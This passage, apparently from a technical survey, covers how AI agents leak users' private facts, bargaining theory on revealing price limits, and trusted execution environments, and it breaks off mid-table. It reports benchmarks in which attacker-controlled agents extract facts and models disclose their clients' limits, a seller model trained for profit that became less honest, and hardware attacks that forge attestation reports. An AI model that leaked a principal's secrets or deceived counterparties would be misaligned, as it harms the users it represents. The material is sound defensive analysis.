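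A vaguer version of a fact can still reveal too much. Staab and colleagues prefer to leave out a fact when the task allows it, and to generalise only when the general version is harmless. They note that replacing a diagnosis with "medical issue" still reveals that the person has one. By the same reasoning, "needs refrigerated medicine" gives the travel company too much information, while "needs a fridge" is probably acceptable. They think the agent should ask the user only if the task is useful enough and the context doesn't settle the question.

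#### Results and costs

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 144 cases of their own, each with four agents and 30 stored facts. An attacker controlled one or two agents in each case. The agents used Claude Haiku 4.5 and had to answer five multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.6 Luna was the judge.

| Protection | Improper deliveries per run | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.84 | 81.0% |
| Judge checks only the release from memory | 10.47 | 83.3% |
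| Judge checks each transfer as it happens | 6.11 | 80.7% |
| Auto-Region | 1.49 | 80.0% |
| Full-Scope | 0.62 | 77.9% |

Looking ahead along the route clearly helped, and in this set-up it reduced accuracy only slightly. Accuracy fell more when Claude Haiku 4.5 also did the judging, from 81% without protection to 68% in Auto-Region mode and 62% in Full-Scope mode.

The method takes a lot of computation. To protect the answers to five questions, the judge processed about 133,000 tokens (the pieces of text that language models read and write) per run in Auto-Region mode and 145,000 in Full-Scope mode, roughly the length of a 100,000-word book. Full-Scope uses more tokens because agents later in the route have to make their own requests for facts that it withheld earlier.

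The same researchers designed the method and the test, and the code of the two most similar systems was not available for comparison. The method also assumes that the plan stays fixed and that the system can monitor every message. Both assumptions are more plausible inside one organisation than between two. The traveller's assistant can judge whether the travel company should know about her allergy, but it doesn't know which hotels, insurers or marketing agents the company might pass that information to. The check could cover them only if the company accurately declared its recipients, as P3P once asked websites to do.

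### Comparing the leakage rates

The studies count different things as leaks and divide by different totals:

| Study | What counts as a leak | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| ConVerse | The assistant reveals the item under attack | Share of attacks that succeed |
| Juneja and colleagues | A reader can infer a secret, even from a hint | Share of secrets |
| AgentLeak | Any fact outside the permitted set appears | Share of runs with at least one leak |
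| YS and colleagues | A restricted fact appears in public or reaches a forbidden recipient | Rate of violations, including repeated ones |
| Gupta and colleagues | An agent passes on an unsuitable fact, or a fact reaches the wrong user | Share of such facts that leak in at least one of three runs |
| Wu and colleagues | An unsuitable fact arrives, or completes a forbidden combination | Number of deliveries per run |

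AgentLeak's 68.8% therefore doesn't mean that its agents were more careless than GPT-5 in MAGPIE, at 25.0%. A typical AgentLeak scenario has 26 facts that the agents shouldn't share, and one leak is enough to count the run. If each fact leaked independently with probability *p*, the share of runs with a leak would be

`1 − (1 − p)^26`

This equals 68.8% when *p* is about 4.4%. Real leaks are not independent, because an agent that attaches a whole file leaks many facts at once. The true share of facts leaked could therefore be considerably higher, but it can't be calculated from AgentLeak's main results, which record only whether each channel leaked.

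Repeated runs have a similar effect in PiSAs. A fact that leaks 10% of the time has a 27% chance of leaking at least once in three independent runs. PiSAs would therefore report a higher rate than a study that ran each scenario once, even if the agents behaved identically.

Comparisons within a study are more reliable evidence than any of the percentages alone. AgentLeak examined outputs and messages from the same runs, MAGPIE gave the same tasks with and without an instruction, and PiSAs changed the layout while keeping the scenarios. In these comparisons, instructions to keep secrets help less than one would hope, and a safeguard on one channel can leave leakage through another unchanged or make it worse.

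None of the main leakage rates reflects how much harm a leak would do. AgentLeak has a severity scale, on which a diagnosis counts for 1.0 and an email address for 0.5, but the main results don't use it. If the traveller's assistant revealed the title of a lunch appointment, most of these measures would count that the same as revealing her budget ceiling, which could cost her several hundred euros.

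## Price bargaining and the cost of revealing private values

The traveller's budget ceiling is her reservation price, the most she would pay for the trip. The travel company also has a reservation price, the least it would accept, which we can suppose is €1,400 for the Lisbon package. Any price between that and her €2,000 ceiling leaves both sides better off than no deal. Their combined gain is €600, and the price determines only how they divide it. At €1,640, the price in the payment example, she gains €360 and the company gains €240.

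### A leaked ceiling and a final offer

Suppose the company's agent can make one final offer, which the traveller must accept or refuse. If the agent knows her ceiling, it asks for €2,000, or a euro less to be safe. Refusing would leave her without a trip, so she accepts, and the company gets nearly all of the €600.

Without that knowledge, the agent has to guess. Suppose it considers every ceiling between €1,200 and €2,200 equally likely. At a price of *p*, it earns *p* − 1,400 on each sale, and the share of customers who accept is (2,200 − *p*)/1,000. Multiplying the two gives the average profit per customer, which is highest at €1,800. The traveller accepts that price and keeps €200, which is the amount the leak costs her in this example.

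Secrecy also prevents some sales. A customer with a ceiling of €1,600 refuses the €1,800 offer, although both sides would gain at a price of €1,500. This happens with the 40% of customers whose ceilings are between €1,400 and €1,800. The combined gain averages €240 per customer, compared with €320 if the company knew every ceiling. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026) attributes such losses to screening, in which a seller sets a high price to profit from the customers who will pay it. A company that knew every ceiling would make every worthwhile sale, but its customers would gain nothing.

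All this depends on the company's power to make the last offer. If the assistant had that power and knew about the €1,400, the traveller would get the €600. Competition also protects her. Even a company that knows her ceiling can't charge €2,000 if a rival offers a similar package for €1,600. This protection requires that the companies' agents don't coordinate their prices, and competition law restricts such coordination.

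### Language models with private limits

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain with each other over cars, houses and electronics. The seller's agent knew the wholesale price. The buyer's agent had a budget, which ranged from 20% below wholesale to 20% above retail, and instructions not to reveal it unless necessary. The researchers read some of the conversations in which buyers paid more than the retail price. Often the seller had asked for the budget early, the buyer had revealed it, and the seller then moved its offers towards that figure. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

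Buyers also accepted prices above their budgets in 0.4% to 11.8% of cases, depending on the model. A year later, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reported similar mistakes by weaker models. In its 9,840 simulated supply negotiations, the weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, while the strongest tier never did.

The buyers in Zhu and colleagues' study bargained less when they had more to spend. Their average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the largest budget than with the smallest. Part of this gap probably arises because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can buy only at a discount. But buyers with large budgets also tended to accept the first price within their limit. An assistant can therefore lose money because of a budget it never reveals, which is another reason to keep the budget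 in a separate program.

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured how much an agent loses by revealing its limit, the least its principal would accept. In 1,764 scenarios, such as refunds and disputed bills, an agent that knew this limit negotiated with a rule-based program. If the agent stated its limit, the program offered exactly that amount and would not raise it. A careful negotiator, also a rule-based program, obtained 70% of the available gain, but it obtained nothing when it added one sentence stating its limit.

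That zero follows from the rules of the test. How often language models stated their client's limit is more informative, and the rate ranged from 2% to 80% of episodes across 17 open-weight models. In one episode, a model asked an internet provider for a $165 credit and added that its client would not settle for less than $145. The provider's side offered $145. Sixteen of the 17 models stated the limit more often than they accepted a deal worse than it, so a guard that only blocks bad deals would miss the more common failure.

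Other language models may not exploit a leaked limit so ruthlessly. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models bargain against copies of themselves over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, both sides named a price at the same time and could add a message. If the buyer's price was at least the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. In some runs one side knew both limits, while the other knew only its own limit and the range of the opponent's. The table gives the share of the available gain that went to the side with less information:

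| Model | Buyer's share when only the seller knew both limits | Seller's share when only the buyer knew both limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

In every case, the better-informed side got less than half, the opposite of what theory predicts. The uninformed agents often started with demands the other side could never have accepted, which worked like a tough opening position. The informed agents made softer offers and conceded more, but they were not more honest. A language model rated their messages between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (complete openness).

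This is weak reassurance for the traveller. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit as a seller. Its prices rose by 35% or 47% of the available gain, depending on the training method, and its honesty rating fell. With the second method, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money. A company doesn't need to train a model, since a few lines of ordinary code can do what Liu's program did. It can also store a buyer's limit that its current agent fails to exploit, then use that limit after an upgrade.

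### Incentive compatibility

Both sides have a reason to misreport their limits even if a protocol tries to avoid the problems of disclosure and secrecy by having a neutral program collect the limits in confidence and set the price halfway between them. If both are honest, the price is €1,700. If the traveller's assistant understates its maximum as €1,800, the price falls to €1,600. The company's agent can similarly raise the price by overstating its minimum. When both misreport, they can miss a deal that would have benefited both.

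A mechanism is incentive compatible if each side does best by reporting its true limit when it expects the other side to be honest. Splitting the difference is not incentive compatible. Agents could use many other protocols, with more rounds, deposits or free conversation, too many to examine one by one.

By the revelation principle, every equilibrium of a bargaining game, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, has an honest equivalent with the same outcomes. The equivalent is a program that takes both sides' limits as input, computes what each would have done in the original game, and carries out the result. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) explains that a side that gained by lying to this program would also have gained by changing its strategy in the original game, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.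 To show that no protocol can achieve a result, it is therefore enough to show that no honest mechanism can.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite used this principle to prove that private information generally prevents some worthwhile trades. Their theorem has these conditions:

- One seller and one buyer bargain over a single indivisible item.
- Each knows its own value for the item and sees the other's as an independent random number. Any value within a known range is possible.
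- The two ranges overlap, so a deal may or may not be worthwhile.
- Both sides are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain.
- Either side can refuse to take part if it expects to lose.
- No outsider adds money.

Under these conditions, no incentive-compatible mechanism produces a trade in every case where the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

The program can reward honesty by charging the traveller the company's reported minimum and paying the company her reported ceiling. Each side's report then affects whether a deal takes place but not the price that side pays or receives, so both can safely tell the truth. But the traveller pays €1,400 and the company receives €2,000, so somebody has to supply the other €600. When both limits are equally likely to lie anywhere in the same range, the average subsidy equals the entire average gain from trade. Myerson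 and Satterthwaite prove that no scheme can work with a smaller subsidy.

The theorem holds only under certain conditions. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's counterexample, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade, and neither side has to reveal a number. A fixed price can also work when the ranges don't overlap. If everyone knew that the company's minimum was at most €1,500 and that every customer would pay at least €1,600, a price of €1,550 would always work. Miceli-Barone and colleagues chose ranges that don't overlap, so the theorem doesn't explain their few failed deals.

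Agents in real markets seldom have this knowledge. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites the theorem as context for its finding that even the strongest agents left some gains unrealised.

### A sealed-bid double auction

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a simple game that shows how large the loss can be. The seller's cost *c* and the buyer's value *v* are each uniform between 0 and 1, meaning that every number in the range is equally likely. Both sides name a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least the seller's ask, they trade at the average of the two. One equilibrium has these strategies:

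`seller's ask = 2/3 c + 1/4`

`buyer's bid = 2/3 v + 1/12`

The buyer's formula comes from weighing two effects. If she raises her bid *b* slightly, she gets a few extra deals, each worth about *v* − *b* to her. But she also pays half of the increase in every deal she would have got anyway. The seller's asks start at 1/4 and are spread evenly above it, so the two effects balance when

`v − b = (b − 1/4)/2`

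which gives the bid above. The same reasoning gives the seller's ask.

A trade takes place if 2/3 *v* + 1/12 is at least 2/3 *c* + 1/4, which simplifies to *v* − *c* ≥ 1/4. The two sides miss every deal with a smaller gain. To find the average gain, let *d* be the difference *v* − *c*. Its probability density is 1 − *d* for positive values, so

`average gain = ∫ d(1 − d) dd, from 1/4 to 1, = 9/64`

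If every worthwhile trade took place, the integral would start at 0 and equal 1/6. The auction therefore achieves 27/32 of the possible gain, about 84%. The 44% of worthwhile deals it misses are those with the smallest gains.

For the trip, 0 stands for €1,200 and 1 for €2,200. The traveller's assistant bids €1,817, the company's agent asks €1,583, and they trade at €1,700. If the traveller's ceiling were €1,600, her assistant would bid €1,550, which is below the company's ask, so they would not trade and would miss a gain of €200.

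The next table compares this auction with other arrangements by average gain per encounter, to the nearest euro, when the company's minimum also varies between €1,200 and €2,200. The averages include the half of encounters in which no deal is worthwhile.

| Arrangement | Combined gain | Traveller | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company knows her ceiling and makes a final offer | €167 | €0 | €167 |
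| The company makes a final offer without knowing it | €125 | €42 | €83 |
| Fixed price of €1,700, which either side can refuse | €125 | €63 | €63 |
| Double auction | €141 | €70 | €70 |

According to Myerson and Satterthwaite, no bargaining game that lets both sides refuse can do better than €141 here. But this result depends on the uniform distribution and on both agents playing these strategies. *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction* (Satterthwaite and Williams, 1989) proves that such auctions have many equilibria for a class of beliefs, and that for most beliefs these equilibria fall short of the best achievable result.

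The fixed price deserves more attention than its total suggests, because an assistant that accepts €1,700 reveals only that the ceiling is at least that high. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price can achieve at least half of the possible gain when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. But somebody still has to choose the price, and a company that chooses its own will tend towards the second row of the table.

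More participants also reduce the problem. In *The Optimality of a Simple Market Mechanism*, Satterthwaite and Williams (2002) ranked market mechanisms by how quickly each one's worst-case inefficiency shrinks as the market grows. They found none better than a double auction with a single price for everyone.

### What a trusted mediator can do

A mediator could run the honest equivalent of this auction. Both agents would report their true limits to it, and it would approve a deal only if they were at least €250 apart. On the scale used here, it would set this price:

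`price = (ceiling + company's minimum + €1,700)/3`

For €2,000 and €1,400, this again gives €1,700. The agents no longer need a bidding strategy, and neither sees the other's limit before the deal. The combined gain remains €141, because the theorem also applies to a mediator without money of its own.

The mediator has to keep both figures secret and apply the rule even when this seems wasteful. If the limits are €200 apart, it must refuse the deal without telling the parties how close they were. Otherwise they would negotiate again, and agents that expected a second chance would have less reason to report honestly the first time.

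The price itself also reveals something. The company knows its own minimum, so after the deal it can solve the formula for the traveller's ceiling:

`3 × €1,700 − €1,400 − €1,700 = €2,000`

The mediator has kept her secret for the current trip but not for the next one. To protect it on later trips, either the rule must reveal less, as a fixed price does, or something must prevent the company from keeping or using the result.

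A mediator may also have interests of its own, as a booking platform does. Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out how a broker can maximise its profit in the uniform case. The broker arranges a deal only if the traveller's limit exceeds the company's by at least half the range, here €500. It would charge the traveller €1,900, pay the company €1,500 and keep €400. The average combined gain would fall to €83, with half going to the broker. *Single-Sample Bilateral Trade with a Broker* (2026) reports that researchers paid this model little attention until 2025. Sealed hardware could protect the figures and prove which rule the mediator applies, but the parties would still have to check that the rule was fair.

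### When silence gives the answer

In these models, nobody can prove a limit. Other facts are easier to prove, especially with a signed credential that reveals one fact at a time. The traveller can choose which of these facts to show, but Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published arguments in 1981 that such a choice may give no advantage.

Suppose the travel company also sells medical insurance. Four equally common kinds of customer cost it an average of €20, €40, €60 and €80 in claims, and each customer can prove which kind she is at no cost. The company charges each customer what it expects her claims to cost.

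1. If nobody proves anything, everyone pays the average of €50.
2. The €20 customers prove their good health and pay €20. The average cost of the others is €60, so the insurer raises the price for silent customers to €60.
3. The €40 customers now gain by proving their costs too. The price for silence rises to €70.
4. The €60 customers follow, and silence costs €80.

Economists call this unravelling. If the traveller's diabetes puts her in the last group, she pays the same price whether she discloses it or refuses to answer. The others have given up their privacy to avoid being placed in that group.

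The process can stop early for several reasons. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) lists the cost of disclosure and doubts about whether a player can prove anything. If a proof costs €15, the €60 customers stay silent because providing it would save them only €10, so the last group pays €70. If many customers have no digital credential, a customer may be silent only because they lack one.

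Unravelling can also fail because proving one fact can reveal another. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, a country could avoid a war by letting inspectors see how strong its army is, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point, so it refuses and the war takes place. Similarly, a doctor's letter might prove that the traveller's diabetes is well controlled while revealing another condition. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) gives further conditions under which someone can hold back provable facts and do as well as if she could have committed to a disclosure policy in advance.

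#### Proving a budget ceiling

The budget ceiling doesn't fit the insurance example, because a company that knew the traveller's exact ceiling would take her whole gain. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies such cases and finds that, in some equilibria, people are worse off when they can prove a private fact. Suppose customers can prove their ceilings and the company assumes that anyone who stays silent has a ceiling of €2,200. It then offers silent customers a price of €2,200 and everyone else a price equal to their ceiling, so no customer gains anything. When nobody could prove a ceiling, the traveller gained €200.

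A proof that reveals less than the exact ceiling could help. The company in the earlier example, whose minimum is €1,400, offers €1,800 to customers it knows nothing about. If a customer proves only that her ceiling is below €1,800, the company offers €1,600, the most profitable price for that group. A customer with a ceiling of €1,700 then takes the trip and gains €100, whereas she would have refused the offer of €1,800. The customers who stay silent all have ceilings of at least €1,800, and the company's best offer to them is still €1,800. The proof therefore helps some customers and the company without harming anyone, but it requires a credential that can show more than just the exact figure, such as that the ceiling is below a given amount.

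#### When to restrict questions

A right to refuse protects the traveller only if enough people with nothing to hide also stay silent, and asking a question makes fewer of them do so. When nobody asks about health, most healthy customers won't think of sending a certificate, so silence reveals little. A form with a box for the certificate gives them an easy way to save money, and the seller can then identify the rest by their empty boxes.

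A protocol should therefore restrict what the company may ask when answers are easy to prove, the company knows this, everyone agrees on which answers are good news, and the company can offer worse terms to people who don't answer. MCP's rule that a user may decline a form isn't enough in these cases, because the server may react to the refusal. The EU's wallet rule comes closer, since it limits what a business may ask for. If people don't agree on which answers are good news, as with a preference for window or aisle seats, a right to refuse is enough.

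Restricting questions doesn't help if healthy customers send their certificates unasked. Their assistants might do this automatically once they notice that it lowers the price. The protocol or the law then has to prevent the insurer from receiving this information or using it to set prices. A closed message format with no field for health certificates would block both the question and the unrequested answer. However, customers who were paying €20 would go back to paying €50.

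### Conditional disclosure

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that an agent reveal a private fact only if the other agent has bound itself to a stated response. Both sides submit programs that can examine each other before either reveals anything. For the Lisbon trip, the process could look like this:

1. The assistant's program holds proof of the traveller's ceiling, and the company's program holds proof of its minimum.
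2. Each program checks whether the other will reveal its limit and trade at the midpoint.
3. If both will, they exchange the proofs and trade at €1,700.
4. If the company's program would use the ceiling to demand €2,000, the assistant's program reveals nothing and refuses to trade.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, with these programs, any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each side at least what it could secure while the others were punishing it. This includes outcomes in which every worthwhile trade takes place, even under the conditions of the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. The theorem doesn't rule this out because the programs exchange proofs, which make false reports impossible, so no one needs an incentive to report honestly.

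Unlike an ordinary proof, the method also protects the country with a weak point. That country can admit the inspectors if the other side has bound itself to accept a peaceful division and not to attack.

One technical difficulty is circularity. If each program waits to see what the other would do, neither ever finishes. DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a program that simulates the other but, with a small probability *ε*, cooperates without checking. A shared random signal makes all copies do this at the same moment, which ends the chain of simulations. It also makes the program slightly exploitable. A cheat can gain at most

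`((1 − ε)^−2 − 1) × the largest possible payoff`

With *ε* at 1%, this is about 2% of the largest payoff.

The practical assumptions are more demanding. Each side has to know that the code it examined is the code that will run. Reading the code must not reveal the private facts, so DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both agents in a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything it shouldn't. The two sides also have to agree on a fair outcome in advance, but the company may prefer a rule that gives it two thirds of the gain. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledged that human institutions and AI systems both lacked the necessary transparency and ability to commit. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code or commitment strategies may be impractical.

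For price bargaining, the hardest assumption to satisfy is that both sides can prove their limits. A bank can certify how much money the traveller has, but not how much she would pay for a week in Lisbon. A signed mandate with a maximum of €2,000 proves only what she has authorised, and she could have signed one for €1,700 instead. If the assistant can choose which ceiling to prove, it again has an incentive to understate it, and the theorem applies again. The company can prove what it pays the hotel and the airline, but not what it could earn by selling the same room to someone else.

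Conditional disclosure is better suited to facts that have an independent source, such as a medical record. The assistant could reveal the nut allergy only to a program that will send it to the kitchen, use it for nothing else and delete it after the trip. The assistant would need to be sure that the company was running that program and had no other way to copy the data.

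## NDAI agreements and agents that forget

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed part of a processor that can prove which code it runs. The computer's operator cannot read or alter what runs inside. A TEE could therefore give the traveller's assistant evidence that the company's program deletes what it receives. One detailed proposal for letting agents with different principals interact in a TEE concerns the sale of ideas, where a buyer who has seen an idea may no longer need to pay for it.

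### Arrow's disclosure paradox

Suppose a software firm wants to sell the travel company a method for predicting which Lisbon hotel rooms will stay empty. The company won't pay for the method before seeing it, but once it has seen it, it can use it without paying. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, called this a "fundamental paradox" in the demand for information. He expected buyers to rely on the average value of similar information, and therefore to buy the wrong things.

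The law helps only partly, because a patent publishes the method and a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) works only if the firm can detect and prove a breach. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Dushnitsky and Shaver on 1,600 start-ups, which found that many never formed a relationship with an investor, possibly because the founders feared imitation.

The traveller faces a similar problem when she asks for a medical insurance quote. The insurer needs her health notes to set a price, and it still has them if she declines the offer.

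### How the agents meet

Stephenson and colleagues propose that both sides send agents into a TEE, which works like an NDA that nobody has to enforce in court. For the hotel method, the order of moves would be:

1. The firm knows what the method is worth, but the company doesn't.
2. Each side decides whether to use the TEE. If either refuses, they negotiate in the ordinary way.
3. The company gives its agent a budget, and the firm gives its agent the method.
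4. Inside the TEE, the firm's agent shows the method to the company's agent, which evaluates it. The two agents bargain over a price.
5. If both accept, the TEE releases the method to the company and the payment to the firm. If either withdraws or time runs out, the TEE deletes the session and releases nothing.

The idea of a buyer that forgets is slightly older than NDAI agreements. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) simulated a market in which language models examined information for their principals and forgot what they didn't buy.

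Zero-knowledge proofs, a possibly simpler alternative, show that a statement is true without revealing why, but Stephenson and colleagues object that a buyer has to know which statements to ask about. For example, someone who wants a forklift might accept proof that something lifts 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, and then receive an elephant.

### The model with numbers

Suppose the method is worth €1 million if the company invests in it, and the firm could earn 40% of that alone. The possible outcomes are:

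| Outcome | Firm receives | Company receives |
|---|---|---|
| The firm shows nothing | €400,000 | €0 |
| The firm shows everything and the company copies it | €0 | €1,000,000 |
| The agents agree inside the TEE | €700,000 | €300,000 |

Without the TEE, a company that has seen the method always does better by copying it than by paying. The firm foresees this and shows nothing. With the TEE, the company can't copy the method before it pays, so the firm's agent can reveal all of it. The model assumes that the agents split the extra €600,000 equally. If *a* is the share of the value *v* that the seller could earn alone, this gives

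`price = (1 + a)/2 × v`

Stephenson and colleagues prove that, with reliable agents and sufficient security, full disclosure at this price is the only equilibrium.

The bargaining theorems don't rule this out, because a buyer can verify an idea by examining it, which isn't true of a budget ceiling. The company's agent can test the forecasts, and the firm can't show a better method than it has. But the model assumes that both sides know *a*. If the firm could pass off its 40% as 60%, the price would rise to €800,000, so the firm would again have an incentive to misreport.

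### The security threshold

TEEs can fail, so Stephenson and colleagues also consider splitting the secret among TEEs from several providers. In their example there are five providers, and any three can reconstruct the secret together, while two learn nothing. Three dishonest providers would each gain *v*/3, but each would pay a penalty *C* if someone caught them. If *q* is the probability of detection, cheating doesn't pay as long as

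`(1 − q) × v/3 ≤ q × C`

The largest value that is safe to disclose is therefore

`Φ = 3 × q/(1 − q) × C`

A seller whose idea is worth more than Φ should disclose only a part worth Φ. If Φ were €600,000 for the hotel method, the firm would sell that part for €420,000 and earn €160,000 from the rest on its own. Its total would be €580,000, compared with €400,000 without a deal. This assumes the method can be divided, but a forecasting method may be useless without its last step, or the buyer may be able to work out the rest from the first half.

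Stephenson and colleagues estimate Φ at about $1.03 billion. They assume a detection probability of 0.5% for one provider and 4.4% for three, since larger conspiracies are easier to notice. They set the penalty at $7.5 billion, a fifth of the estimated value of the whole TEE cloud business. They call these assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and the result depends heavily on them. If colluding didn't make providers easier to detect, their formula would give about $340 million. With a single TEE, it would give about $38 million.

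The single TEE may be the more realistic case. The agents have to read the whole idea to judge it, and running a large language model across five machines without assembling the idea on any of them would take far more computation than running it on one. The penalty also deters only someone with a $7.5 billion business to lose, so it wouldn't deter a dishonest technician.

### When the agents make mistakes

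Two limits contain the damage from a faulty agent. The company's agent can't spend more than its budget, and the firm's agent rejects any price below the agreed share. Suppose the company's agent has a budget of €750,000 and mistakenly tries to pay €900,000 for the hotel method. The budget limits the overpayment to €50,000 instead of €200,000. If the company's agent offers only €650,000, the firm's agent refuses, and the TEE deletes the method.

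Stephenson and colleagues calculate how much error a buyer can tolerate when the seller's share is 60%. Without a budget cap, the buyer loses money on average once errors can exceed 40% of the value of the best possible idea. With a cap, this threshold rises to 60%.

"NDAI Agreements" also claims that the two limits preserve most of the gains from trade, but its own error model doesn't support this. Half of all errors in the model are underpayments, and the seller's agent rejects every one, even if the price is only one euro too low, so half of the deals fail. A more lenient agent could accept anything above the €400,000 that the seller would earn alone, but the buyer would then have a reason to instruct its agent to bid low.

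The limits are more useful against manipulation. If the firm's agent persuades the company's agent to accept a ridiculous price, the cap still holds, as long as ordinary code enforces it and the language model can't change it.

### Remote attestation step by step

Remote attestation is the procedure by which a TEE proves to someone elsewhere which program it is running. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, describe the version for Intel's TDX, which protects whole virtual machines. If the traveller wanted an insurance quote, it could work like this:

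1. The insurer publishes its program's source code. Independent experts check that the program deletes her health notes unless she buys a policy. Anyone can compile the code and compute its hash.
2. A server loads the program into a TEE. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory, and Intel's module records a hash of what it loaded, called the measurement.
3. Her assistant sends a fresh random number, so that the insurer can't reuse an old report.
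4. The program requests a report that contains the measurement and a hash of two things: the random number and a public encryption key.
5. Intel's quoting program signs the report. A second Intel program vouches for the signing key, using a key derived from the chip, and a certificate from Intel vouches for the chip's key.
6. The assistant checks the signatures, the random number and the measurement. If everything matches, it encrypts the health notes with the public key and sends them.

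A privacy policy only describes what the insurer intends to do. Before the assistant sends anything, attestation gives it evidence about the program, and only that program can decrypt the notes. If the program has no instruction to save or send the notes, they disappear when the program ends.

This works only if the program keeps no logs and sends nothing to an outside language model. The model therefore has to run inside the protected environment too, usually on an AI chip. One of the two approaches Anthropic describes uses chips with built-in TEE support. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites tests of Nvidia's Hopper chips in which the slowdown from using a TEE stayed within 7%.

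Auditing probably costs more, since someone has to check the program again after every update. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that attestation shows which code the machine loaded, but not whether that code is correct. Hardware also changes. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel plans to phase out SGX, the TEE that Stephenson and colleagues use as their example, in favour of TDX.

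### Forged reports

An attacker who can forge attestation reports can promise to delete information and then keep it. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, forged such reports using a device that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The device cost less than $1,000, mostly for second-hand parts. They used it to extract a certification key from an Intel machine whose official status was fully up to date, and could then sign reports for programs running outside any TEE.

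De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) reduced the cost of parts to $159 in *DDRop*. Their device blocks selected writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data. An attacker needs physical access to the server only once, to install the device, but must also control the host's software. The researchers made a malicious virtual machine produce a valid Intel report containing a legitimate virtual machine's measurement.

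Intel and AMD consider tampering with the memory connection out of scope for their TEEs. This exclusion is more reasonable when an independent cloud provider owns the server than when the insurer does, but an ordinary TEE report doesn't identify the owner. Rezabek and colleagues, who include Andrew Miller of the NDAI paper, therefore combine the TEE's report with one from a security chip that the cloud provider certifies. The assistant checks that both reports describe the same machine. The researchers built a prototype on Google Cloud. In *TEE Anchor* (2026), an organisation similarly vouches for the machines it manages.

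Proof of location doesn't protect against the cloud provider's own staff, or against attackers who control the host's software. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes Mior, an attack on AMD servers made public in November. The attacker needs control of the BIOS and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), plus a device such as a graphics card, but doesn't have to tamper with the memory hardware. In tests, researchers used Mior to read and change a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts, and they also forged a report. AMD has released one firmware fix and planned to send server makers another in December.

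A genuine report does not guarantee that the client is connected to the server it describes. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers tested seven ways of tying a report to an encrypted connection. None prevented an attacker from showing the client a legitimate server's report while diverting the client's data to another machine.

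TEEs therefore make cheating harder but don't rule it out. Few people would mount such an attack to learn about one nut allergy, but an insurer that can forge reports can collect health notes from all its customers. Φ should be compared with the total value of all users' information.

### What a price or a refusal reveals

Even a perfect TEE has to release the outcome. If the insurer's program sends the insurer a premium of €80, the insurer learns that the traveller is in its most expensive group. The program could avoid this by showing the price only to the traveller until she accepts.

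A refusal can also reveal information, because the buyer writes its own agent's instructions. The travel company could tell its agent to withdraw if the hotel method uses weather data and to make an offer if it doesn't. The TEE deletes the method, but the company learns the answer from whether its agent made an offer. With a different yes-or-no question in each of twenty sessions, the company could distinguish about a million possibilities. The seller should therefore limit the number of sessions and insist on approving the instructions given to the buyer's agent.

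The design deletes only what the parties reveal in failed negotiations. After a successful deal, the buyer keeps the idea, and the recipient likewise keeps any data the traveller sends in order to book.

Schlegel and Sun show that a company may itself gain from forgetting. In an example they adapt from Wei Dai, a seller meets the same customer twice. Suppose the travel company sells airport lounge passes, and each customer values a pass at the same amount on both trips, between €0 and €100. A company that remembers its customers charges €30 on the first trip. It then charges €60 on the second trip to those who bought and €30 again to those who didn't. Customers anticipate this, so only those who value the pass at €60 or more buy the first time. The company earns an average of €45 per customer over the two trips. If it can prove that it forgets, it charges €50 each time and earns an average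 of €50.

Forgetting protects the traveller's information but doesn't guarantee her a better deal. On the same figures, the customers' average gain falls from €32.50 to €25, because those who hid their interest lose the low price.

### Language models inside a TEE

Attestation can identify a language model but can't show what the model will do with a secret. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested whether models recognize when disclosure is safe. In 2,000 runs, ten models played an inventor's agent answering an investor's agent about ten inventions. Another model scored each answer from 0 (no disclosure) to 1 (full disclosure).

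| What the inventor's agent learned | All ten models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
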